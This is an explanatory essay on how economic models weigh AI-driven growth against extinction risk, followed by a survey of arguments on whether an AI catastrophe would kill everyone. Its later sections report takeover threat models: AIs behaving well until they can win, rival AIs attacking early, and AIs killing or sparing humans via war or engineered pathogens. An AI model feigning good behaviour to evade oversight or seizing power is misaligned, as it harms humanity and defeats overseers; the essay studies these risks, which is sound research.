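# Extinction or a range of disasters: how economic models represent AI catastrophe

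## How do economists weigh AI growth against the risk of extinction?

Economic models of AI catastrophe treat advanced artificial intelligence as a gamble that could make people much richer but could also kill them. A society that uses the technology gets faster growth and runs some risk of disaster, while a society that declines gets neither. Economists then ask how much risk the growth is worth.

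In most of these models, humanity either prospers or goes extinct. But an AI disaster could also kill a tenth of the world's people, or wreck economies for a generation and then pass. It is harder to say whether these lesser disasters should make society more or less willing to accept AI risk. It makes sense to start with the two-outcome models because every later complication changes one of their parts.

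In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, presents the simplest form of the gamble by asking under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. Suppose that AI would raise growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that there is a small chance it kills everyone. Jones called this the Oppenheimer question in a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker, adds up everybody's well-being and chooses the option with the higher expected total.

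### Putting income and survival on one scale

The planner has to compare a richer life with a lost one, so both need the same units. Economists start with a utility function, which converts a person's yearly consumption (roughly, what she spends on goods and services) into well-being. The usual choice has constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

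Here c is consumption, in units where today's US average equals 1, and ū is a constant. The parameter γ, called risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ = 1 ("log utility"), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. The first doubling from today's level then adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and all possible doublings together add 1. For any γ above 1, economists call utility bounded, because no amount of consumption can raise it above ū.

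Jones sets the utility of death at zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but it means that life is worth having only if its utility is positive. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a large enough constant ū, everyone in the model would be better off dead.

Jones estimates ū from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. US agencies generally use about $10 million. A Stanford business school article on Jones's work (Gilson 2026) explains that, at this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of US output per person. In the working-paper version of the argument, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones applies the $10 million to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year,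 so a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption per person.

With γ = 2, that figure of six forces ū to be 7. An average American today has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would take her to 7. Most of what follows comes from those two numbers. (They also imply that a person living on less than a seventh of average US consumption, somewhat under $6,000 a year, is worse off than dead, which few people would accept as a description of the world's poor.)

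The planner also discounts the future, counting next year's welfare slightly less than this year's because people are impatient and some will have died. Births have the opposite effect. The effective discount rate combines all three factors. At a rate of 2%, a constant stream of well-being that lasts forever is worth 50 times its yearly amount.

### How long to run AI

In Jones's static model the planner chooses one thing, the number of years T for which to run AI. Consumption grows at rate g while AI is running, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years consumption has reached c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is its starting level, and the probability that humanity is still there is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The survivors then consume the same amount forever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare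 is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Now consider one more year of AI. It brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c) per person. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The planner carries on as long as the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

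u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about six today. The right side is the growth that AI delivers per unit of extinction risk. Population and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Intuitively, the planner uses AI until the marginal value of the lost lives exceeds the growth gain, according to notes on a lecture that Jones gave at Princeton, published by Markus' Academy (2023).

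If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner switches AI on only if it adds more than six percentage points of growth for each percentage point of annual extinction risk.

With growth of 10% a year and an annual extinction risk of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner runs AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption, up from six. Under log utility, that value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an increase of four requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

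With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the run lasts 2.4 years and the risk is 2%. The growth rate, the yearly risk of extinction and today's value of life are the same in all three cases. The run is shorter when γ is higher because the value of extra consumption falls faster, so the potential loss outweighs the gain sooner.

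Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. If the annual risk doubles to 2%, g/δ falls to five. That is below six, the number of years of consumption that a year of life is worth today, so the planner never starts using AI for any γ of 1 or more. But that threshold depends as much on how consumption is measured as on anything about AI. Jones (2025), a later paper with the same title as the 2025 talk, puts US consumption per person at $56,000. At that level, a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. A planner with log utility would then use AI at a 2% annual risk for roughly five years, accepting about a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

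The growth figure is also deliberately generous. Halving it to 5% has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the risk. More recently, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks that resist automation will delay the large gains and may speed up the risks, since a bad actor needs to break only one link in a chain. In his slides on that work, he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". The static model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow when AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, lets it grow at 2% and spreads the risk over time. For γ just above 1, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

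People with different incomes will also disagree about the gamble. With γ = 2, someone who consumes twice the US average values a year of life at 13 years of her consumption and wants no AI, even at a 1% annual risk. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would run AI for about eleven years. Jones applies the same reasoning to poor countries, where an extra thousand dollars matters more. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), a Stanford business school article republished by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he adds that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

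### A single roll of the dice

Nobody knows the annual risk, so Jones's one-time-risk model asks for the largest risk worth taking. Society either adopts AI for good or never does. If it adopts, everyone dies at once with probability δ, which is now the chance of extinction on that single occasion. Otherwise everyone alive enjoys faster growth from then on. Because death has a utility of zero, the extinction branch adds nothing to the total, and the planner uses AI if

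U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction, δ, at which using AI is at least as good as not using it. At the cutoff, (1 − δ) × U(with AI) equals U(without AI), so δ = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

When γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, and the effective discount rate is 2%, half from mortality and half from impatience net of births. Welfare per person is the discounted value of 7 a year forever, which is 7/0.02, or 350, minus the discounted sum of 1/c, the utility people lose by not being infinitely rich. Without AI, consumption grows at 2%, so this loss shrinks by 2% a year on top of the 2% discounting. Its sum is 1/0.04, or 25, which leaves welfare at 325. With AI, consumption grows at 10%, the loss sums to 1/0.12, or 8.3, and welfare is 341.7. The cutoff extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

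So growth five times as fast, forever, raises welfare by only about 5%. The shortfall was small to begin with, and ordinary growth would have removed most of it anyway. Infinite consumption on the first day, the extreme form of what economists call a singularity, would remove the rest and bring welfare to 350, which raises the extinction cutoff to only 7.1%.

Jones reports the following extinction cutoffs, in which halved mortality means that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200:

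| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The journal version seems to have changed some of these numbers, though the pattern is the same. In his 2025 talk, Jones summarised the published findings as a cutoff of 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, rising to about 25% when AI halves mortality. Houlden describes a version of the model in which the planner discounts future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own futures at another, which probably explains the difference.

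The cutoffs in the first two columns depend on γ. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner will take any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. That is partly reasoning backwards from the answer, though a large economic literature also supports such values on other grounds. The cutoffs also differ a good deal for values of γ between 1 and 2. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for AI that raises growth to 10%, twice the cutoff for γ = 2.

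A more basic concern is that a γ estimated from ordinary economic behaviour may not apply to extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that using CRRA utility this way assumes that a parameter describing how one person trades consumption today against consumption later also describes humanity's willingness to risk its own existence. These attitudes are not obviously the same, and there is no market from which to estimate the second. Growiec and Prettner use the function themselves but ask readers to treat the results with caution.

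### Lives against lives

For γ of 2 or 3, the largest jump in the table comes from longer lives. When AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, because people are more likely to live to enjoy the future. With γ = 2, a stream of 7 a year is then worth 7/0.015, or about 467. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 leaves 458, and the cutoff becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

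Extra years of life remain valuable even when consumption has brought utility close to its ceiling. The Markus' Academy notes describe this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. Most of the 29% comes from lower mortality rather than growth. A person who discounts her own future at 1% a year and faces a 1% chance of dying each year has an effective discount rate of 2%. Halving her mortality lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes her remaining life worth a third more at a constant standard of living. She would therefore break even if she had to accept a one-in-four chance of immediate death in exchange. Houlden uses the same reasoning to explain why the cutoffs in the later version settle near 25%.

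Giving more weight to future generations makes the planner more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but less cautious if it halves mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate without any gain in lifespan, the highest extinction risk the planner accepts for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2. This cutoff goes to zero as the effective discount rate does, because an endless future is then at stake and even a singularity offers only a finite improvement. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The effective rate with AI is then only 0.05%, so the planner is weighing a future worth 2,000 years of utility with AI against one worth about 180 without it.

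The 91% figure depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In his second example, a fixed number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed span, and there is no discounting. Doubling that span doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would still accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. In the article that SIEPR republished, Jones cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

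All of these mortality results depend on counting a death from extinction the same as any other death. In the static model, if m is the ordinary death rate, a person's chance of living through T years of AI is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters to her. At the end of the working paper, Jones points out that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each gives any particular person a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people instinctively feel the two are not equivalent, and acting on that instinct could mean accepting less risk of extinction than his cutoffs allow.

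## Which AI models assume extinction or nothing, and why?

Most economists who model AI risk follow Jones in assuming that a catastrophe always kills everyone, even when the dangers they describe or the data they borrow are less extreme.

### Extinction risk at pandemic prices

In his 2025 paper on mitigation, Jones assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should spend on making it safer. People live through a first period of about ten years, and at the end of it everyone dies with probability δ(x), where x is what each person has spent on safety. They divide their income between x and consumption c to maximise

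u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here V is the well-being they can expect from the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much well-being today as it saves in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The term −δ′(x) is the fall in extinction risk from one more unit of spending. Jones rearranges this condition so that he can put a number on each part. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then s/(1 − s) equals the effectiveness of spending (the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending), times the risk itself, times the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. That value is about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). With a 1% risk and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the product is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP on safety.

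Jones's full calibration assumes that spending is more effective. The risk of extinction is 1% with no spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimum is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Nobody knows these parameters, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations in which the risk varies between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that spending can remove varies between 0% and 100%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. At a risk of 0.1%, with everything else at its baseline value, optimal spending is zero.

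To make such sums plausible, Jones points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He admits the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and nobody thinks the 4% was optimal. The risks also differ in kind, because Covid-19 killed about one American in 300, while a 0.3% risk of extinction will most likely kill nobody but might kill everybody. Jones can use the pandemic to calibrate extinction risk because his baseline counts only a person's own chance of dying.

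Jones's 15.8% of GDP would therefore apply equally to an AI disaster that was certain to kill 1% of people and otherwise left the world as it was. The two cases differ once he includes future generations, giving them a weight that triples the loss from extinction and raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP. Most of those generations would still be born after a disaster that killed 1% of people, so there would be no reason to triple the loss from it.

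### Survivors who drop out of the calculation

Growiec and Prettner describe a wider range of outcomes in the latest version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, from April 2026. They start with the arrival of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and give it probability p₁. With probability p₂ it then takes over society's main decisions. Its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃). If they don't, the AI may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change (p₄), in which case it is "non-corrigible". The probability of doom is

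p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner expect abundance only if an aligned and corrigible AI takes over, because they think slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth.

Several outcomes lie between abundance and extinction. If transformative AI never arrives, growth goes on much as before, and if it arrives but doesn't take over, growth is somewhat faster. Neither is a catastrophe. People could survive a takeover but permanently lose control of their future, perhaps after years of mounting pollution or loss of purpose. The AI that runs the economy could also stop working, leaving people to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive state and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would recover.

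Their welfare calculations leave out these last two outcomes and always treat doom as utility dropping to zero, either immediately or later. Suppose AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the 0.0028 in its table.) Alternatively, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

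Adding survivors to these formulas would be easy, but the result would depend heavily on where utility reaches zero. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence as well as at death, so a population stuck at subsistence forever would count as extinct, while anything much better than subsistence would count as almost no loss. Their published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if consumption were measured in dollars and a person could live on one dollar a year. With γ = 2, losing 99% of consumption would then lower a person's yearly utility by only 0.2%. In Jones's calibration with the same γ, losing 86% of average US consumption is as bad as dying.

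The same choice of scale explains much of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's extinction cutoffs and Jones's. With γ = 2 and the growth and discount rates above, their planner accepts an extinction risk of up to about 0.001%. If today's consumption were seven times the zero point, as in Jones's model, the same formula would give a cutoff of nearly 8%.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

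In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study risk that continues over time. They define an "existential catastrophe" as either human extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". People could in principle survive the second kind, but only if their lives and all later lives had no more value than if nobody existed. The definition excludes a permanently bad but bearable future and a terrible century followed by recovery.

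The hazard rate δ is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at a given moment. The probability of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the sum of all the hazards up to then. Civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for that sum to stay finite. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

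This argument assumes that technology passes through each level only once, but a civilization recovering from a collapse would pass through some levels again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention a shock that returns the world to 1924 and say that humanity would largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century. Suppose that getting from the technology of 1924 to today's carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. A civilization that had to do this twice would have only an 81% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. A disaster could therefore raise the risk of extinction even if everyone survived it, but the model includes no such disasters. If faster AI progress made them more likely, it might no longer lower the total risk.

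The kind of loss also affects how much a richer society will pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard may rise and then fall as people grow richer, because they will give up a larger share of their consumption to stay alive. They note that this effect is absent from the models of the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, which treat a catastrophe as equivalent to a percentage cut in consumption. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, avoiding a 1% chance of losing a year of life is worth 6% of a year's consumption today, and 13% once consumption has doubled. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing half of a year's consumption is worth about 1% at either income. Growth would therefore make people more careful about AI that might kill them, but not about AI that might only make them poorer.

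In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which zero growth is perfectly safe. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. The catastrophe they want to avoid is still existential.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also assumes a single catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control, in a model of how fast to develop AI. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Putting safety research first can cut that to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.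 Gan reports both figures without converting one into the other, so the model doesn't need an estimate of how bad a loss of control would be. This works only because there is a single catastrophe. If catastrophes varied in size, anyone setting a limit on the monthly risk would have to specify which ones it covered.

### Damage without extinction

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) comes closest to modelling a disaster that varies in size. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If so, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology is. In the paper's numerical example, half of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage in each is between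 one and five times what the sector produces.

In this model, a disaster kills nobody but can still be severe, and society chooses its exposure by deciding how many sectors adopt AI. Suppose the two technologies are equally productive when disaster strikes. If only the least dangerous tenth of sectors have adopted AI, the lasting damage is about 6% of total output. If every sector has adopted it, the damage is about 150%. Net output is then negative, which makes little literal sense but counts as worse than producing nothing.

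Tying damage to capability also changes the effect of growth. Jones's planner accepts more extinction risk when AI brings faster growth, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model faster growth also makes the stuck sectors more harmful. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Part of the delay comes from waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous.

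Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, tries to estimate the cost of "normal" AI risks, as opposed to existential ones. He puts the probability at 0.002% to 0.006% by 2100 and the expected cost at $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. But he gets the cost by multiplying that probability by $9 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, which assumes the disaster kills everyone. If a normal disaster killed one person in a thousand, the same probabilities would imply an expected cost of only $1.4 billion to $4.3 billion. The probabilities are also weak evidence, since Herzog derives them from a projection of US productivity growth and uses no data on AI accidents or misuse. They can't support his conclusion that most AI applications need little or no regulation.

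Some recent work includes outcomes that people survive. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models both extinction and a "singularity" in which AI's owners gain while ordinary households lose out. Households can't buy the private shares that would protect them. If they are risk-averse enough, they would rather pay to stop AI, even when the winners gain more than the losers lose. A higher risk of extinction weakens this motive because it makes households less likely to survive as losers. This odd result depends on giving extinction a utility of zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes more outcomes: recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. But it is a framework for analysing risk and doesn't weigh these outcomes against economic growth.

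The main models compare as follows:

| Model | Who dies | What survivors consume | Can it recur? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, mitigation | Everyone | No survivors | No | No |
| Growiec and Prettner, welfare results | Everyone, at once or later | No survivors | No | No |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Everyone, or welfare is lost just as completely | Nothing that makes life worth living | No | No |
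| Gan | Not specified | Not specified | No | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Nobody | Output minus damage that grows with AI | No, but the damage continues | In half of the affected sectors |
| Herzog, cost estimate | Everyone, in effect | Not specified | Not modelled | Not modelled |

### Why economists keep to one outcome

Extinction is easy to handle mathematically because it leaves no later decisions to model. If the hazard is constant, it adds to the discount rate. If a disaster leaves survivors, the economist also has to model the later choices of a smaller or poorer society, which another disaster might hit. Acemoglu and Lensman have to keep track of every sector that is stuck with the harmful technology. They keep the problem solvable by assuming that people are risk-neutral, so an extra dollar is worth as much to the destitute as to the rich. This assumption removes γ, the parameter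 that most affects Jones's extinction cutoffs.

The size of the catastrophe hardly matters for some questions, such as what makes it more or less likely, so a single bad outcome is a reasonable simplification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AI and gives each a fixed loss, D, if disaster occurs. Payoffs are linear in D, so at a given probability of disaster, D could equally be the average of many possible losses. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise ask how competition and firms' resources change the probability of doom.

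An extinction term also needs just one probability, and many experts have offered a p(doom). Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates even for the four probabilities in their own scenarios, so they made up illustrative ones. A full severity distribution would require many more guesses, which can be rough. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, take a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, and double it to 20% to allow for lesser misuses.

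People can mean different things by the same p(doom) figure. Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but model all of it as extinction. This overstates the loss if an expert's p(doom) includes futures in which people survive, because the model treats those survivors as dead. If the expert meant only extinction, the model leaves out all smaller disasters and understates the loss.

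Economists who want to show that society spends too little on safety may not need to model smaller disasters. Jones finds a case for large spending from extinction alone, and Growiec and Prettner call their risk estimates conservative because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. A model that counts only extinction is much less helpful for deciding which safety measures to fund. It would assign no benefit to a vaccine that stopped an engineered virus from killing a tenth of humanity, but would treat a shelter that prevented extinction by keeping a tenth of humanity alive as a complete success, despite billions of deaths.

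## Would an AI catastrophe kill everyone or only some?

A model loses little by leaving out smaller disasters if they are very unlikely. Some writers on AI risk think they are, because they expect advanced AI to kill either almost nobody or everybody. In statistical terms, they think the severity distribution is bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks, one near "little harm" and one at "everyone dies", with little probability in between.

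Other researchers expect many AI disasters to stop short of extinction. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups often have different disasters in mind.

### How small does the middle have to be?

Let p be the probability of extinction and q the probability of a mass-casualty catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Let ψ be the average share of people that such a catastrophe kills. Ignoring smaller disasters, expected deaths are p + qψ as a share of the population. A model with only an extinction term misses this fraction of them:

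qψ / (p + qψ)

Suppose a catastrophe that kills some people but not everyone has a probability q of 1% and would kill a share ψ of 30% of the population. It then adds 0.3 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. A model that includes only extinction omits 3% of expected deaths if the probability of extinction is 10%, 23% if it is 1%, and 75% if it is 0.1%.

In all three cases, 99% of the probability lies at the two ends, so a low probability alone doesn't justify ignoring the middle. Its expected deaths (each death toll multiplied by its probability) must be small compared with those from extinction.

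The result also depends on how much worse extinction is than the deaths alone. If extinction counts three times as heavily as those deaths because future generations are lost, as in one of Jones's calculations, the 23% falls to 9% and the 75% falls to 50%. Counting survivors' losses would raise both figures.

### Why the deaths might be all or nothing

John-Clark Levin makes the most explicit case for two peaks in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong. He argues that people would resist an AI desperately if, for example, its factories were about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and then lets the rest live.

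He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low until the number of patients overwhelms them, and deaths can then rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if it loses, massacres can follow.

Finally, Levin calls killing about half of humanity "a narrow target". Roughly half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35% or 50%. Only a narrow range of speeds and impact angles produces forces that kill about half the passengers. He thinks only a similarly narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

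The argument about defences shows that deaths can jump, but not that they jump to 100% of the population. A tenfold rise from 1% to 10% would be an intermediate outcome. Sudden failures can also produce disasters of every size, with larger ones being rarer. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses how jumps in an AI system's behaviour near a threshold can produce this heavy-tailed pattern of damage.

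The airliner comparison works only if a catastrophe affects everyone similarly. It fits an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable, since people share an atmosphere, but it is a poor fit for a war or cyberattack that hits some countries much harder than others. Levin himself gives an 8% chance to an outcome that kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 29% chance to extinction or something very close to it.

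In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI completely indifferent to people might kill everyone rather than leave survivors. It could use the energy stored in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze anyway. Survivors would also be a risk to it, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks killing them would probably be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

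An AI could also destroy humanity as a side effect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that people depend on many physical, chemical and biological conditions, and that an unstoppable AI transforming the whole Earth might disrupt any one of them. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that an AI might keep people alive, but they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that it kills everyone (*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

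All this concerns an AI that can already defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that such an AI needn't be superhuman, since enough human-level AIs could soon rival civilization in population and resources. Weaker systems might cause smaller disasters first, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. An AI that expected to lose would also have reason to behave well until it expected to win. If so, AIs would do little damage until one was strong enough to attack and win.

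### Would every AI wait?

Waiting to attack is also risky for an AI, because its developers may replace it or discover its plans, or a more powerful AI with different goals may appear. The blogger titotal (2024) adds in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the first attack would come from whichever AI most overestimated its chances.

He illustrates this with a simple simulation in which hostile AIs each need ten years to prepare, but each makes its own estimate of that time, with a standard deviation of two years. With a thousand AIs, the first attack typically comes after a little under four years. With ten, it comes after about seven and a half. With three, there is a one-in-eight chance that none attacks too early, because each AI is as likely to overestimate the time it needs as to underestimate it.

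The result depends on the AIs making independent errors. A thousand copies of one model might make nearly the same estimate, and the earliest attack would then come much closer to the right time. Very cautious AIs might also wait until they were almost certain to win, though titotal sees no reason to expect all of them to be that cautious.

Failed attacks don't necessarily produce outcomes between little harm and extinction either. In titotal's illustrative story, the worst attack kills several thousand people before governments act. That is a terrible disaster, but the dead are such a small share of humanity that it still counts as "little harm" in the distribution. To kill a tenth of the world's people, an AI would have to be capable of enormous damage and still lose, or achieve only part of its goal.

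### Would an AI that had won kill everyone?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI that held nearly all power would give up very little by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare people.

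Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes the same argument in a reply to Soares. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many goals they care little about, such as treating fictional characters well. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack similarly weak preferences about people.

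Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it share human values in full. An AI with a slight interest in something like humans might also build a version of them that it liked better. Evidence from existing systems cannot settle the question, because it concerns the preferences of a far more capable AI.

They also disagree about whether survivors would threaten the AI. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would need only a negligible share of its resources to guard against people. If he is right, the threat gives an AI a strong reason to kill everyone only while it is strong enough to do so but too weak to guard against them easily.

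An AI might keep people alive at first because it needed their work. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. People would lose that protection once machines could do all the work.

These arguments make extinction less likely, but they raise the probability of intermediate death tolls less than one might expect. If sparing people takes almost none of an AI's resources, it can spare nearly all of them, so the probability shifts from everyone dying to almost no one dying. A takeover that kills billions but leaves survivors needs some further explanation.

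Conflict is the most plausible reason AIs would kill many people. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to gain and keep control without doing so. Christiano thinks weak AIs might make and carry out threats to force people to back down. He is even more worried about war between powerful AIs. If sparing people delayed a society of AIs by a few days, the delay would matter very little to the society as a whole, but it could make one side lose a war, so neither side might be able to risk it.

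How much of this fighting occurs depends on how quickly one AI becomes dominant. *The Economics of p(doom)* predicts that one probably will, because software is easy to copy and small advantages would compound. Soares also expects any struggle over resources to be short.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Killing everyone is much harder without an AI that can hunt down survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied with an engineer and a mathematician whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. He describes their findings in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

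A war between states would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. AI could start or escalate such a war without having the goal of killing people, for example by giving leaders false information or by responding to an attack faster than people could intervene. But those causes wouldn't make the war continue until everyone had died.

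*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war that kills "almost all humans", but not quite everyone. Countries give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation, each counterattack triggers retaliation by another country, and the drones keep fighting as populations die out. This scenario requires weapons and factories that need very few people to run them.

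An engineered pandemic could come closer to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to reach each isolated community. The attacker may also want to live. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company vaccinates its own staff before releasing pathogens during a conflict with governments.

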